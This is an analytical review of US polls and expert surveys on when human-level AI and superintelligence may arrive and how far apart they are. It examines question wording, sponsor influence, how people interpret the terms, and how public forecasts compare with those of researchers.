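Both descriptions are defensible. The three-year difference is short compared with the decades that some researchers expect, but five years is two and a half times as long as two.

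The answer options make the difference look bigger still. Respondents chose among "already exists", 1–2 years, 3–5, 6–10, 11–20, more than 20 and "never", or said they were not sure. If "never" and "not sure" count as later than any date, the median answer falls at the very start of the 3–5 year band for expert-level AI and of the 6–10 year band for superhuman AI, because 49% is just short of half. The medians may therefore be only about three years apart, although a reader comparing the bands sees a move from "3–5 years" to "6–10 years".

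The institute was also making a different point from Bryson Gillette, which was comparing human-level AI with superintelligence. The institute was arguing that the public expects transformative AI soon, and for that argument five years is hardly different from two.

Respondents had just read about timescales of months and weeks, so someone who expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take three years could reasonably have rated a "quick" step unlikely. Yet three years is short enough to count as a rapid takeoff, and it falls between the zero-year difference in the AIMS medians and the roughly thirteen years in Public First's 2024 poll. Low ratings in this survey are therefore weak evidence that the public expects a slow takeoff.

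### How the sentence about weeks may have affected the answers

The pollster credited the idea of a step within weeks to "many AI researchers" and explained how it could happen. That probably raised the ratings for a quick step by persuading some people who had never thought about the matter. It may also have drawn the two dates closer together. But the sentence also implied a very strict meaning of "quickly", which would have lowered the ratings of people who expected a gap of a few years.

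The sentence is defensible because it states only that researchers believe the step *could* be this fast. But researchers in earlier surveys tended to think superintelligence unlikely even within two years of human-level AI. Respondents heard only about the fast end of expert opinion.

Another detail may have widened the gap between the dates. The survey described Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as actively working on expert-level AI, but described only Meta and OpenAI as intending to build superhuman AI. A respondent with no other information could easily conclude that superhuman AI was at an earlier stage.

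The pollster could have measured these effects by showing the sentence to only a random half of the sample. Instead, the ratings describe what Americans think after reading one side of the argument. They are still informative, because roughly two-thirds of respondents gave ratings below near-certainty even after reading it.

### What people wanted to happen to each level

Respondents also chose how developers should proceed with each level. The firm called people "not bought in" if they wanted a level never developed, or developed only after it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. It called them "bought in" if they wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

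| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Only once proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| *Not bought in (total)* | *57%* | *64%* |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |

Opposition is seven points higher for superhuman AI, but the share answering "never" is thirteen points higher. The larger change is thus from conditional opposition to outright rejection. Support for development hardly differs between the two levels, and nearly all of the additional opposition matches a fall in the ambiguous group. (The 34% comes from subtracting 30% from 64%. The firm's summary also puts the "bought in" share for expert-level AI at just under one in ten, although its detailed results give 17%.)

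Most people took the same broad position on both levels. Of those not bought in on superhuman AI, 18% were ambiguous or bought in on expert-level AI, which is about 11 or 12% of all adults. The share not bought in was only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, so some people must have moved in the opposite direction. At most about 52% of adults were not bought in on both levels, so around 5% or more opposed expert-level AI under current conditions but did not take the same position on superhuman AI. A few might have thought a superhuman system would be wise enough to trust, but it seems more likely that respondents were tired or confused.

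The breakdown by test score appears to contain a misprint. It lists 71% of high scorers as not bought in on expert-level AI and 72% on superhuman AI, which would suggest that the best-informed people saw almost no difference between the levels. But the three positions of high scorers on expert-level AI add up to 109%, and 71% is too high to fit the overall figure of 57%, given the other two groups' answers. A figure of 61% would fix both problems.

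With that correction, opposition rises from expert-level to superhuman AI by eleven points among high scorers, six among moderate scorers and four among low scorers. High scorers were therefore more inclined both to expect a quick step and to treat the two levels differently. This combination is surprising, because a person who thinks expert-level AI will become superhuman within months has little reason to accept the first while opposing the second. But these are group averages, and the people who expected a quick step may not be the ones who treated the levels differently.

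### How the design may have widened the difference

Respondents read a description of each level before giving an opinion. The description of expert-level AI mentioned "many benefits" and "significant risks", while the description of superhuman AI mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The stronger wording about risk could explain some of the increase in opposition.

Respondents also rated different lists of reasons for and against developing each level. On average, 68% called a benefit of expert-level AI a good reason to develop it, and 60% did so for a benefit of superhuman AI. The average for risks, as reasons not to develop, rose by less than three points. It looks as if the public finds superhuman AI less attractive more than it finds it more frightening, but the items differ too much to settle that. The closest matches are these:

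| Reason (expert-level / superhuman) | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with other countries (both) | 60% | 59% |
| Curing diseases / ending disease, ageing and death | 83% | 58% |
| Concentration of wealth and power / of power in whoever creates it | 63% | 65% |
| Systems improving without human permission / beyond human intervention | 59% | 64% |

Competition with other countries, the only item worded the same on both lists, got nearly the same answer on each. The 25-point fall for medicine may show only that many people want cures but don't want to end ageing and death. Human extinction appeared only on the superhuman list, where 66% called it a good reason not to develop the technology, so it is unknown how many would have said the same about expert-level AI.

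The published materials present expert-level AI first and do not indicate that the order varied. A person who has answered "only once proven safe" for the lower level may choose "never" for the higher one mainly to show that it seems worse. Someone who saw superhuman AI first might answer both questions differently. A pollster could test this by reversing the order for half the sample, or by asking two separate groups about one level each.

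The sample may also not represent the country well. Bryson Gillette states that it selected all respondents at random, but not which lists it selected them from. People who answer a pollster's text message or join a survey panel may differ from those who don't. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos used a panel whose members it had recruited by sampling postal addresses, which reduces this kind of self-selection. Bryson Gillette's stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers only chance variation, not self-selection or the effects of wording.

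### The sponsor's interest

The Future of Life Institute released the poll with a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". One of the survey's answer options set almost the same safety condition, and Bryson Gillette's labels included the similar phrase "bought in".

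In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure evidently includes everyone except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible". That group includes people who wanted companies to follow their normal business processes, people with ambiguous views and people who were unsure. Many of them might accept a race of some kind.

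None of this makes the results on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence less believable. Public doubt about a quick takeoff would be inconvenient for a campaign that warns of one, and the institute's web summary leaves the question out. The sponsor's influence is a bigger concern for the attitude figures, which depend heavily on the answer choices people see.

Other polls show how much those choices matter. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems. They preferred standards by 66% to 21%. Three months later, Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll supported a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The question asked whether they supported or opposed the two measures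 together. CBS News, which doesn't campaign on AI, published a poll the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The 30% who answered "never" in 2025 chose from a different set of options again, so that figure is not a fixed measure of support for a ban.

### Later polls

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have asked the public again whether human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is lower than the 64% of 2025, but this doesn't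 show that opposition has fallen, because the earlier survey included adults who were not registered to vote and counted people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe.

The Future of Life Institute's own later poll, *AI Principles* (2026), asked 1,004 likely voters in February about a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sixty-nine percent agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Another item touched on self-improvement, the mechanism behind a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Seventy-six percent agreed that developers must not design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Agreement does not show that respondents expected a quick step, since they could have cared only about the weapons or thought self-improvement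 would take a century to produce anything dangerous.

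## What people take the words to mean

Surveys about human-level AI and superintelligence can measure the gap people expect between the two only if respondents take the terms to mean different levels of ability, and many may not. Some evidence comes from studies in which people described AI in their own words, and more from experiments that changed only the name of a technology and compared the answers. Most of this work is about AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about the gap.

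### How people describe AI

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, asked 250 people to define AI before it tested ways of explaining it. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) groups the answers into four themes: AI imitates human intelligence and can do what humans do; humans create and program it; it is a form of computation; or it is a sentient, autonomous entity. The institute does not say how common each theme was.

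None of the four themes concerns AI that surpasses people. Even the theme of a sentient entity is about having a mind, and people can imagine a conscious, independent machine that is no cleverer than they are. If AI is by definition something that does what humans do, the phrase "human-level AI" adds little to "AI". Someone who thinks this way could say that human-level AI already exists simply because AI does, which may help explain why 28% of Americans told Public First that it exists.

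These definitions are probably out of date. The institute ran the pilot before its survey experiments began in July 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so respondents today have a familiar product to picture.

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports a survey of 500 US adults on 30 October 2025. Respondents said whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and then an AI interviewer asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had pictured AI in abstract or futuristic terms, but Second Raven does not say how many did or whether they imagined superhuman ability. The words "products and services" probably led people to think of things already on sale, so a question about AI's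 future might have prompted more futuristic answers.

People also judged AI by different standards. Among those who considered only its effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered society as well, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. That conclusion is too strong, because the interview came after the rating, so people who already disliked AI may have mentioned jobs or privacy to justify their answer. Still, the same sentence evidently meant different things to different respondents. The problem is probably worse with "superintelligence", because nobody has used a product they could check their idea of it against.

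Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports spoken answers from 1,087 US adults, collected between 23 March and 3 April 2026. The first question asked how they felt about AI in general. A third were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to be in control of it, which is the closest the reported answers come to superhuman AI. Danger to human civilisation comes up only in a later question, which quoted Elon Musk's warnings and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Slingshot summarises the main themes, so a few respondents may have mentioned superintelligence without it appearing in the results.

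Another Slingshot question quoted an AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This nearly describes human-level AI arriving in one part of the economy. Respondents talked about their own work and household finances, and 48% expressed fear or firm opposition. Evidently people can have strong feelings about what human-level AI would do without thinking of it as a level that AI reaches, or of superintelligence as a level above it.

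*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people offer for AI, quotes respondents who compared it to a trained dog, a parrot, a fairy godmother and the Industrial Revolution. One described a creation that would inevitably turn on its maker and destroy them, but also said that it had no intelligence or will of its own. One answer can't show how common this view is, but it does show that a person can imagine AI as catastrophic without imagining it as superhuman.

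People may also understand an idea without bringing it up. Few would mention flying cars if a pollster asked them to define a car, but nearly everyone would know what a flying car was. The open-ended studies suggest that "AI" doesn't usually bring superhuman AI to mind, but they don't show whether people can distinguish superhuman AI from human-level AI when a pollster asks about both.

### Whether levels of ability figure in wider debate

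Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined interviews with a computer analysis of newspapers and Twitter. Jacy Reese Anthis, who was also the first author of the AIMS study, found the 44 interviewees through LinkedIn. They were AI professionals, mainly managers, data scientists, researchers and engineers. Of the 57 interviews, 30 took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. The computer analysis covered 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, up to April 2023. This written material comes closer to public debate than the interviews, which are no guide to what laypeople think.

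The software represented each word as a point in a space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and identified topics from groups of neighbouring words. The researchers labelled the topics and used early versions of them as prompts in the interviews. Participants could also raise their own subjects.

Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates. The first is about method, meaning whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data. The second is about mind, with views ranging from AI as a tool to AI as something like a coworker. The third is about morality, particularly whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

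None of these debates is about how AI's abilities compare with people's. The debate about mind comes closest, since a coworker is roughly at human level, but none of its positions covers a machine far more capable than its coworkers.

Superhuman AI came up in some interviews as part of other arguments. One participant mocked the idea of inventing something smarter and more powerful than people and then enslaving it. A researcher at a leading AI laboratory thought even "superintelligent" systems were too unlike humans to have a point of view. On Twitter, "singularity", a common name for the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, appeared in a topic that the researchers labelled existential risk. The words closest to it there were "take over", "destroy", "utopia" and "wipe out". In this topic at least, the word was associated more with catastrophe and paradise than with a level of ability.

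The method may have missed some discussion of levels because the researchers searched for "artificial general intelligence" but not for "superintelligence". Most newspaper articles about superintelligence would still turn up because they also mention artificial intelligence, but a short tweet might not. The main analysis of newspapers also covered only text within two sentences of a search term. The three debates are one team's interpretation of a very large body of material, which another team might have divided differently.

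Researchers distinguish how independently a machine acts from how much control its user keeps, and a system can score high or low on each. Anthis and colleagues found that their interviewees mostly merged the two into a single line from tool to coworker. People might merge human-level AI and superintelligence in the same way, into a general idea of "very advanced AI", and would then give similar dates for both. The AIMS medians of five years for each level fit this explanation, but also fit a sincere belief in a very short gap.

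The researchers give an example of how a message about superintelligence could lose its meaning. A campaigner warns that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry. Listeners may remember only that it is coming, and some may invest. The study did not measure whether this happens. A claim that superintelligence will follow two years after human-level AI contains even more detail that listeners could forget.

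### How many people have heard of the two ideas

Morning Consult asked 2,203 US adults how much they had seen, read or heard about AGI and about "AI singularity" in its *National Tracking Poll #2304010*, conducted online between 3 and 6 April 2023. It defined AGI as a machine's ability to perform any task a human can, and the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. These definitions roughly correspond to human-level AI and the first step beyond it.

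| Seen, read or heard | AGI | AI singularity |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 18% | 12% |
| Some | 41% | 29% |
| Not much | 22% | 27% |
| Nothing at all | 18% | 32% |

If "a lot" and "some" count as awareness, 59% were aware of AGI and 41% of the singularity. Morning Consult also found that 62% were aware of at least one of them, which implies that about 39% were aware of both, 21% of AGI only and 2 or 3% of the singularity only. So roughly a third of those who had heard of AGI had heard little or nothing about AI going beyond human intelligence. Some of them might first encounter the idea when a pollster asks them when superintelligence will arrive.

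Even these figures probably overstate how many people knew the terms. Each question explained its term, and someone who had read about ChatGPT or seen a film about robots might have counted that as having heard of it. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 26% of US adults said they had heard a lot about AI of any kind in 2022, and 47% said so in 2025. It would be surprising if 18% had really heard a lot about AGI in the spring of 2023, when the term was still fairly specialised, and some of them were probably thinking of AI in general. Awareness of AGI and the singularity has presumably grown since, along with awareness of AI.

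The same respondents also said whether existing AI tools were capable of various things, after reading that some companies had claimed to see signs of AGI in their products. Morning Consult gave the main result in its title, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*. If more than half believed this and only 41% were aware of the singularity, at least about one adult in eleven thought existing tools could achieve something they had barely heard of. "Capable of achieving" is ambiguous. Read literally, the result means that most respondents saw no barrier between the chatbots of early 2023 and superhuman AI, but many may have meant only that AI would get there one day.

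### Experiments that change only the word

In their survey of Americans about high-level machine intelligence, Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned each of 2,000 respondents one of four terms: "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Respondents then selected which of ten technologies, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, they thought used what their term described. The term affected the answers for every technology except social robots that interact with people, even after a statistical correction for running so many tests. After adjustment for how long people spent on the survey, those who saw "automation" selected about one technology more than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" selected about half a technology fewer.

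Laypeople therefore don't treat all technical words as interchangeable. But the experiment was about what each technology is used for, and two words can suggest different uses without suggesting different levels of ability. In a separate experiment in the same survey, respondents said whether AI, robots, or AI and robots together needed careful management. The choice of words made no detectable difference to their answers, so a word can evidently change what people picture without changing whether they think it needs careful management.

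Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021) tested a longer list of words on mostly British participants. Each of the 397 people in their first experiment saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no further description. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 14% in how humanlike it seemed. Participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms and as more competent than "algorithm" or "machine learning".

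The same people then rated the technology on thirteen tasks, using a five-point scale from worse than a human to better than a human. This time the term made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison may have led participants to take every term to mean "not a human". If so, answers to questions that name the human standard, like Public First's about an AI "as smart as a human", should depend less on the label than answers to the AIMS questions, which use the terms alone.

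That conclusion needs some caution. With only about 40 people per term, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. More importantly, none of the ten terms implies a level of ability, as "superintelligence" does.

The task ratings also suggest that people may think about AI's ability one task at a time. In 2021, participants on average rated machines above humans at predicting the weather and identifying faces, but well below them at diagnosing mental illness and judging job interviews. Someone who thinks about AI this way may not picture a single human level at all.

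In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned maintenance work to an employee or evaluated an employee's performance. Overall, they trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence". For assigning work, they trusted a human manager significantly more than either of these, but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot". A researcher who used only one term could therefore have concluded that people distrust machines with this job, or that they don't much mind, depending on the term. (A significant result for one word and not for another does not by itself prove that the two words differ.)

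### How different pictures can change the measured gap

Suppose a survey respondent takes "AGI" to mean a better version of today's chatbots and "superintelligence" to mean a conscious machine that turns on humanity, as in films. They expect the first in two years and the second in seventeen, a gap of fifteen years. If the survey had described only what each system could do, without naming it, the same respondent might have expected AI that matches people at most intellectual work in nine years and AI that far exceeds them in eleven, a gap of two years. Using the names therefore adds thirteen years to the gap, seven because the respondent's picture of AGI is undemanding and six because their picture of superintelligence is frightening.

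This could help explain why AIMS respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI. Some people make the opposite error, such as the Public First respondents who thought human-level AI would have to feel emotions. If a sample includes both groups, their errors may partly cancel out, and the median dates would not show it.

The risk that people interpreted the terms differently is greatest in AIMS, which supplied no definitions. The Swedish question described superintelligence as uncontrollable, which gave every respondent an image something like the film villain. Bryson Gillette described both levels mainly by what they could do, so its difference of about three years is the least likely of these figures to come from mismatched interpretations.

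Giving people a definition doesn't guarantee that they will use it. The 250 people in the FrameWorks Institute pilot first defined AI themselves, then read one of five short definitions that described it as a process for finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data. Only 21% said that their understanding had changed, though some of the others presumably agreed with the definition already. Scores on a set of questions about AI improved after the reading, but practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone read a definition and answered the same questions twice. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. One stated that AI lacks human awareness, but the other mentioned only patterns in data, so a definition can apparently weaken an idea about AI without contradicting it.

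A pollster could measure how labels affect the gap people expect by giving every respondent the same two descriptions of ability and randomly varying the names. Some would see the lower level called "AGI", some would see "human-level AI" and some would see no name, with similar variations for "superintelligence". Any difference between the groups' expected gaps would be due to the names. Asking people afterwards what they had pictured would help explain it.

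## How the public's expectations compare with those of researchers and forecasters

AI researchers have been giving probabilities for the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence since 2012, but no survey seems to have asked researchers and the public the same question about it. Many more surveys ask how soon AI will reach human level or pass earlier milestones. The public expected much faster progress than experts did in 2018 and, on one measure, much slower in 2026.

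### What researchers expect to follow human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to answer their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, and 170 did. They described superintelligence as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was a 10% chance that it would arrive within 2 years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years, but the four groups in the sample disagreed about the longer period.

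| Group | Replies | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

Participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to the pursuit of general AI, supplied 42% of the replies and strongly influenced the overall figure of 75%. Some sceptics also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the theory conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest believed.

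If the median respondent's probability rises evenly from 10% at 2 years to 75% at 30 years, it passes 50% after about 19 years, which gives a rough estimate of the gap. Among the most-cited authors, the probability doesn't reach 50% until 30 years.

These answers predate ChatGPT by a decade, but Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023 and compared the results with those of earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022. They also asked about a dramatic acceleration in technological progress after human-level AI.

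| Median probability, given human-level AI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

By the same rough calculation, the 2023 answers imply a gap of about 24 years. Only about 280 of the 2,778 participants received the questions about vastly better AI, because the researchers divided the topics among them to keep the survey short.

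Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but their median answers about what would follow did not change. A year of startling new products seems to have led them to expect human-level AI sooner, but not to expect a faster move from there to superintelligence. The public's expectations may have changed in the same way.

Researchers also considered a burst of technological progress more likely than AI that vastly outperforms people, at both time horizons. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion within five years was to be broadly correct, and the median answer in all three survey rounds was about even. They conclude that the typical researcher did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

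More recent evidence is less quantitative. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but they disagreed about its timing and speed. Sixteen raised technical obstacles to explosive growth. None of the 25 gave a figure for the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence that could be combined with other estimates.

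The interviews show how much "expert opinion" depends on which experts are asked. Those working at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen sceptical predictions fail first-hand. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. One interviewee thought academics were less aware of what was happening than many members of the public. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the 25 they interviewed through other participants' recommendations, so the sample does not show how views are divided across the field.

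Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use. If companies do this, the public might hear about human-level AI only some time after it existed, and the gap between it and superintelligence would look shorter to them than it was.

Specialists in the risks of advanced AI expect human-level AI early. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. The organisers did not ask when superintelligence would follow. The early date is unsurprising, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. However, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also gives 2033 for forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus,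 as of February 2026.

One informal poll on a forum for the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, did ask about both levels. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* gives a median of 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual tasks of human experts and 2038.5 for "the singularity", which respondents could interpret as they liked. This gap of three and a half years is far shorter than the twenty-odd years implied by the researcher surveys, but close to the three years or so between the public's dates in the Bryson Gillette survey. Both of the shorter gaps come from subtracting medians, and the forum poll's results can't be generalized beyond the people who voted.

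### The public in 2018

In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans for the probability that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human of today. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter of their report on these questions, gives median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. (GovAI is a research centre on the governance of AI.)

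Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers using the method Grace's team had applied to AI researchers' answers in 2016. The public's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. Americans with a degree in computer science or engineering gave slightly lower probabilities than other Americans, but their answers were still much closer to the public's than to the researchers'.

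Part of this 35-year difference must come from the definitions, because outperforming the median person at almost every task is easier than outperforming all workers at every task, which is what the researchers had to imagine. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definitions explain much. They cite a 2017 pilot survey that used what they call the researchers' definition and got similar answers from Americans (a median of 44% by 2027). But the definition they quote from the pilot describes computers that work "with the intelligence of an average human being", which is no stricter than the median-person definition, so the pilot doesn't show how much a stricter definition would change the public's answers.

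A study by Toby Walsh, which the chapter also cites, provides better support. The median expert put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2061, and the median non-expert put it at 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. If Walsh asked both groups the same question, their answers differed by about two decades even with the same definition.

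Another, simpler explanation for the 54% is that people who have no idea whether something will happen often call it fifty-fifty. All 2,000 respondents gave a number for each date, although few can have had a considered view. Many such answers would produce a median near 50% for whichever year came first in the question, and the calculation would then turn that uncertainty into an early forecast. If Zhang and Dafoe had started with a horizon of 25 years instead of 10, the public might have looked far more cautious.

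The public expected high-level machine intelligence soon but was divided on whether to develop it. Thirty-one percent supported developing it, somewhat fewer than supported developing AI in general, while 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% did not know. Asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 34% expected harm, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and possibly lead to human extinction. Just over a quarter expected a good outcome, including 5% who expected an extremely good one. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome an average probability of 27% and an extremely bad one 9%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because each member of the public picked one outcome while the researchers spread their probability over all of them.

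Neither the forecasts nor the attitudes in the 2018 survey concern superintelligence, so the survey doesn't measure how far apart the public thinks human-level AI and superintelligence are. It does show that the public expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers did. Researchers' forecasts have since moved part of the way towards the public's.

### The public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

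Two of the questions used a METR benchmark that measures the longest software tasks an AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. In this version, the AI has to succeed 80% of the time.

| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which AI can do 8-hour tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

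All three groups started from a figure of 1.5 hours and expected it to roughly double by the end of the year, but their expectations diverge after that. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. Together, the public's two medians imply that this would take more than ten years, or about seven years per doubling, while the superforecasters' medians imply about two years in total.

The public's forecast for 2026 was surpassed in less than three weeks. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, double the previous figure. Experts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a round held in late 2025, in which the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of very hard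 programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that round closed.

The panel's experts nevertheless expect AGI much later than AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of its tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

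The median expert's forecast, which assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100, was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 reaches an overall probability of 50% only when this conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The median forecast reaches that level in about 2057, more than twenty years after the AI safety leaders' date of 2033, from a survey taken a few months earlier.

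The two definitions of AGI also put the start of the gap at different levels of ability. A system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk job is some way above the typical human. A footnote to the institute's results describes the milestone as outperforming *top* human performance at most non-physical work, which is even higher and close to some definitions of superintelligence. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence fifteen years later could reasonably give a date around 2050 for this kind of AGI.

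The institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

### How the public can look both early and late

In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median American expected human-level AI in five years. In 2026, the public members of LEAP thought AI would need another eleven years to do a day's programming reliably. These forecasts seem to be in the wrong order, since programming is one of the many jobs that human-level AI could do.

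The two surveys questioned different groups of people. LEAP's public members are largely volunteers who took an active part in earlier research, and LEAP reweights their answers to match the US population. They are used to giving forecasts, and answering dozens of detailed questions about AI may make them more careful about dates than someone who encounters the subject once in an online poll. The three years between the surveys matter too, because by 2026 many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

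The description of the milestone probably matters more. "Human-level AI" lets people set their own standard, and many Americans have set it low enough for existing chatbots to pass. Completing an eight-hour software task with an 80% success rate requires more than good conversation. People who don't write software may also think the task is harder than it is, while experts and superforecasters are more likely to know how quickly AI has been improving on the benchmark.

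Answers to another LEAP question suggest that the public doesn't always expect specific milestones later than experts do. In the late 2025 round, panellists predicted when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a tiny company becoming extremely valuable than a program working unsupervised for a day. Investors' enthusiasm could also produce such companies without much progress in AI.

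How a question is asked strongly affects experts' forecasts, but it can't explain why the public's forecasts in 2018 were earlier than researchers'. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of their participants fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of human-level AI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Zhang and Dafoe gave the public fixed years, which makes researchers' forecasts later. If fixed years affect laypeople in the same way, the gap between the public and researchers in 2018 was even larger than it seemed.

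Expectations about when human-level AI will arrive are also easy to confuse with expectations about how much it will change society. A person can believe that it is nearly here and still doubt that it will change much by 2040, so a poll about impact could make them seem to expect a later arrival than they do. LEAP panellists predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7 and a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

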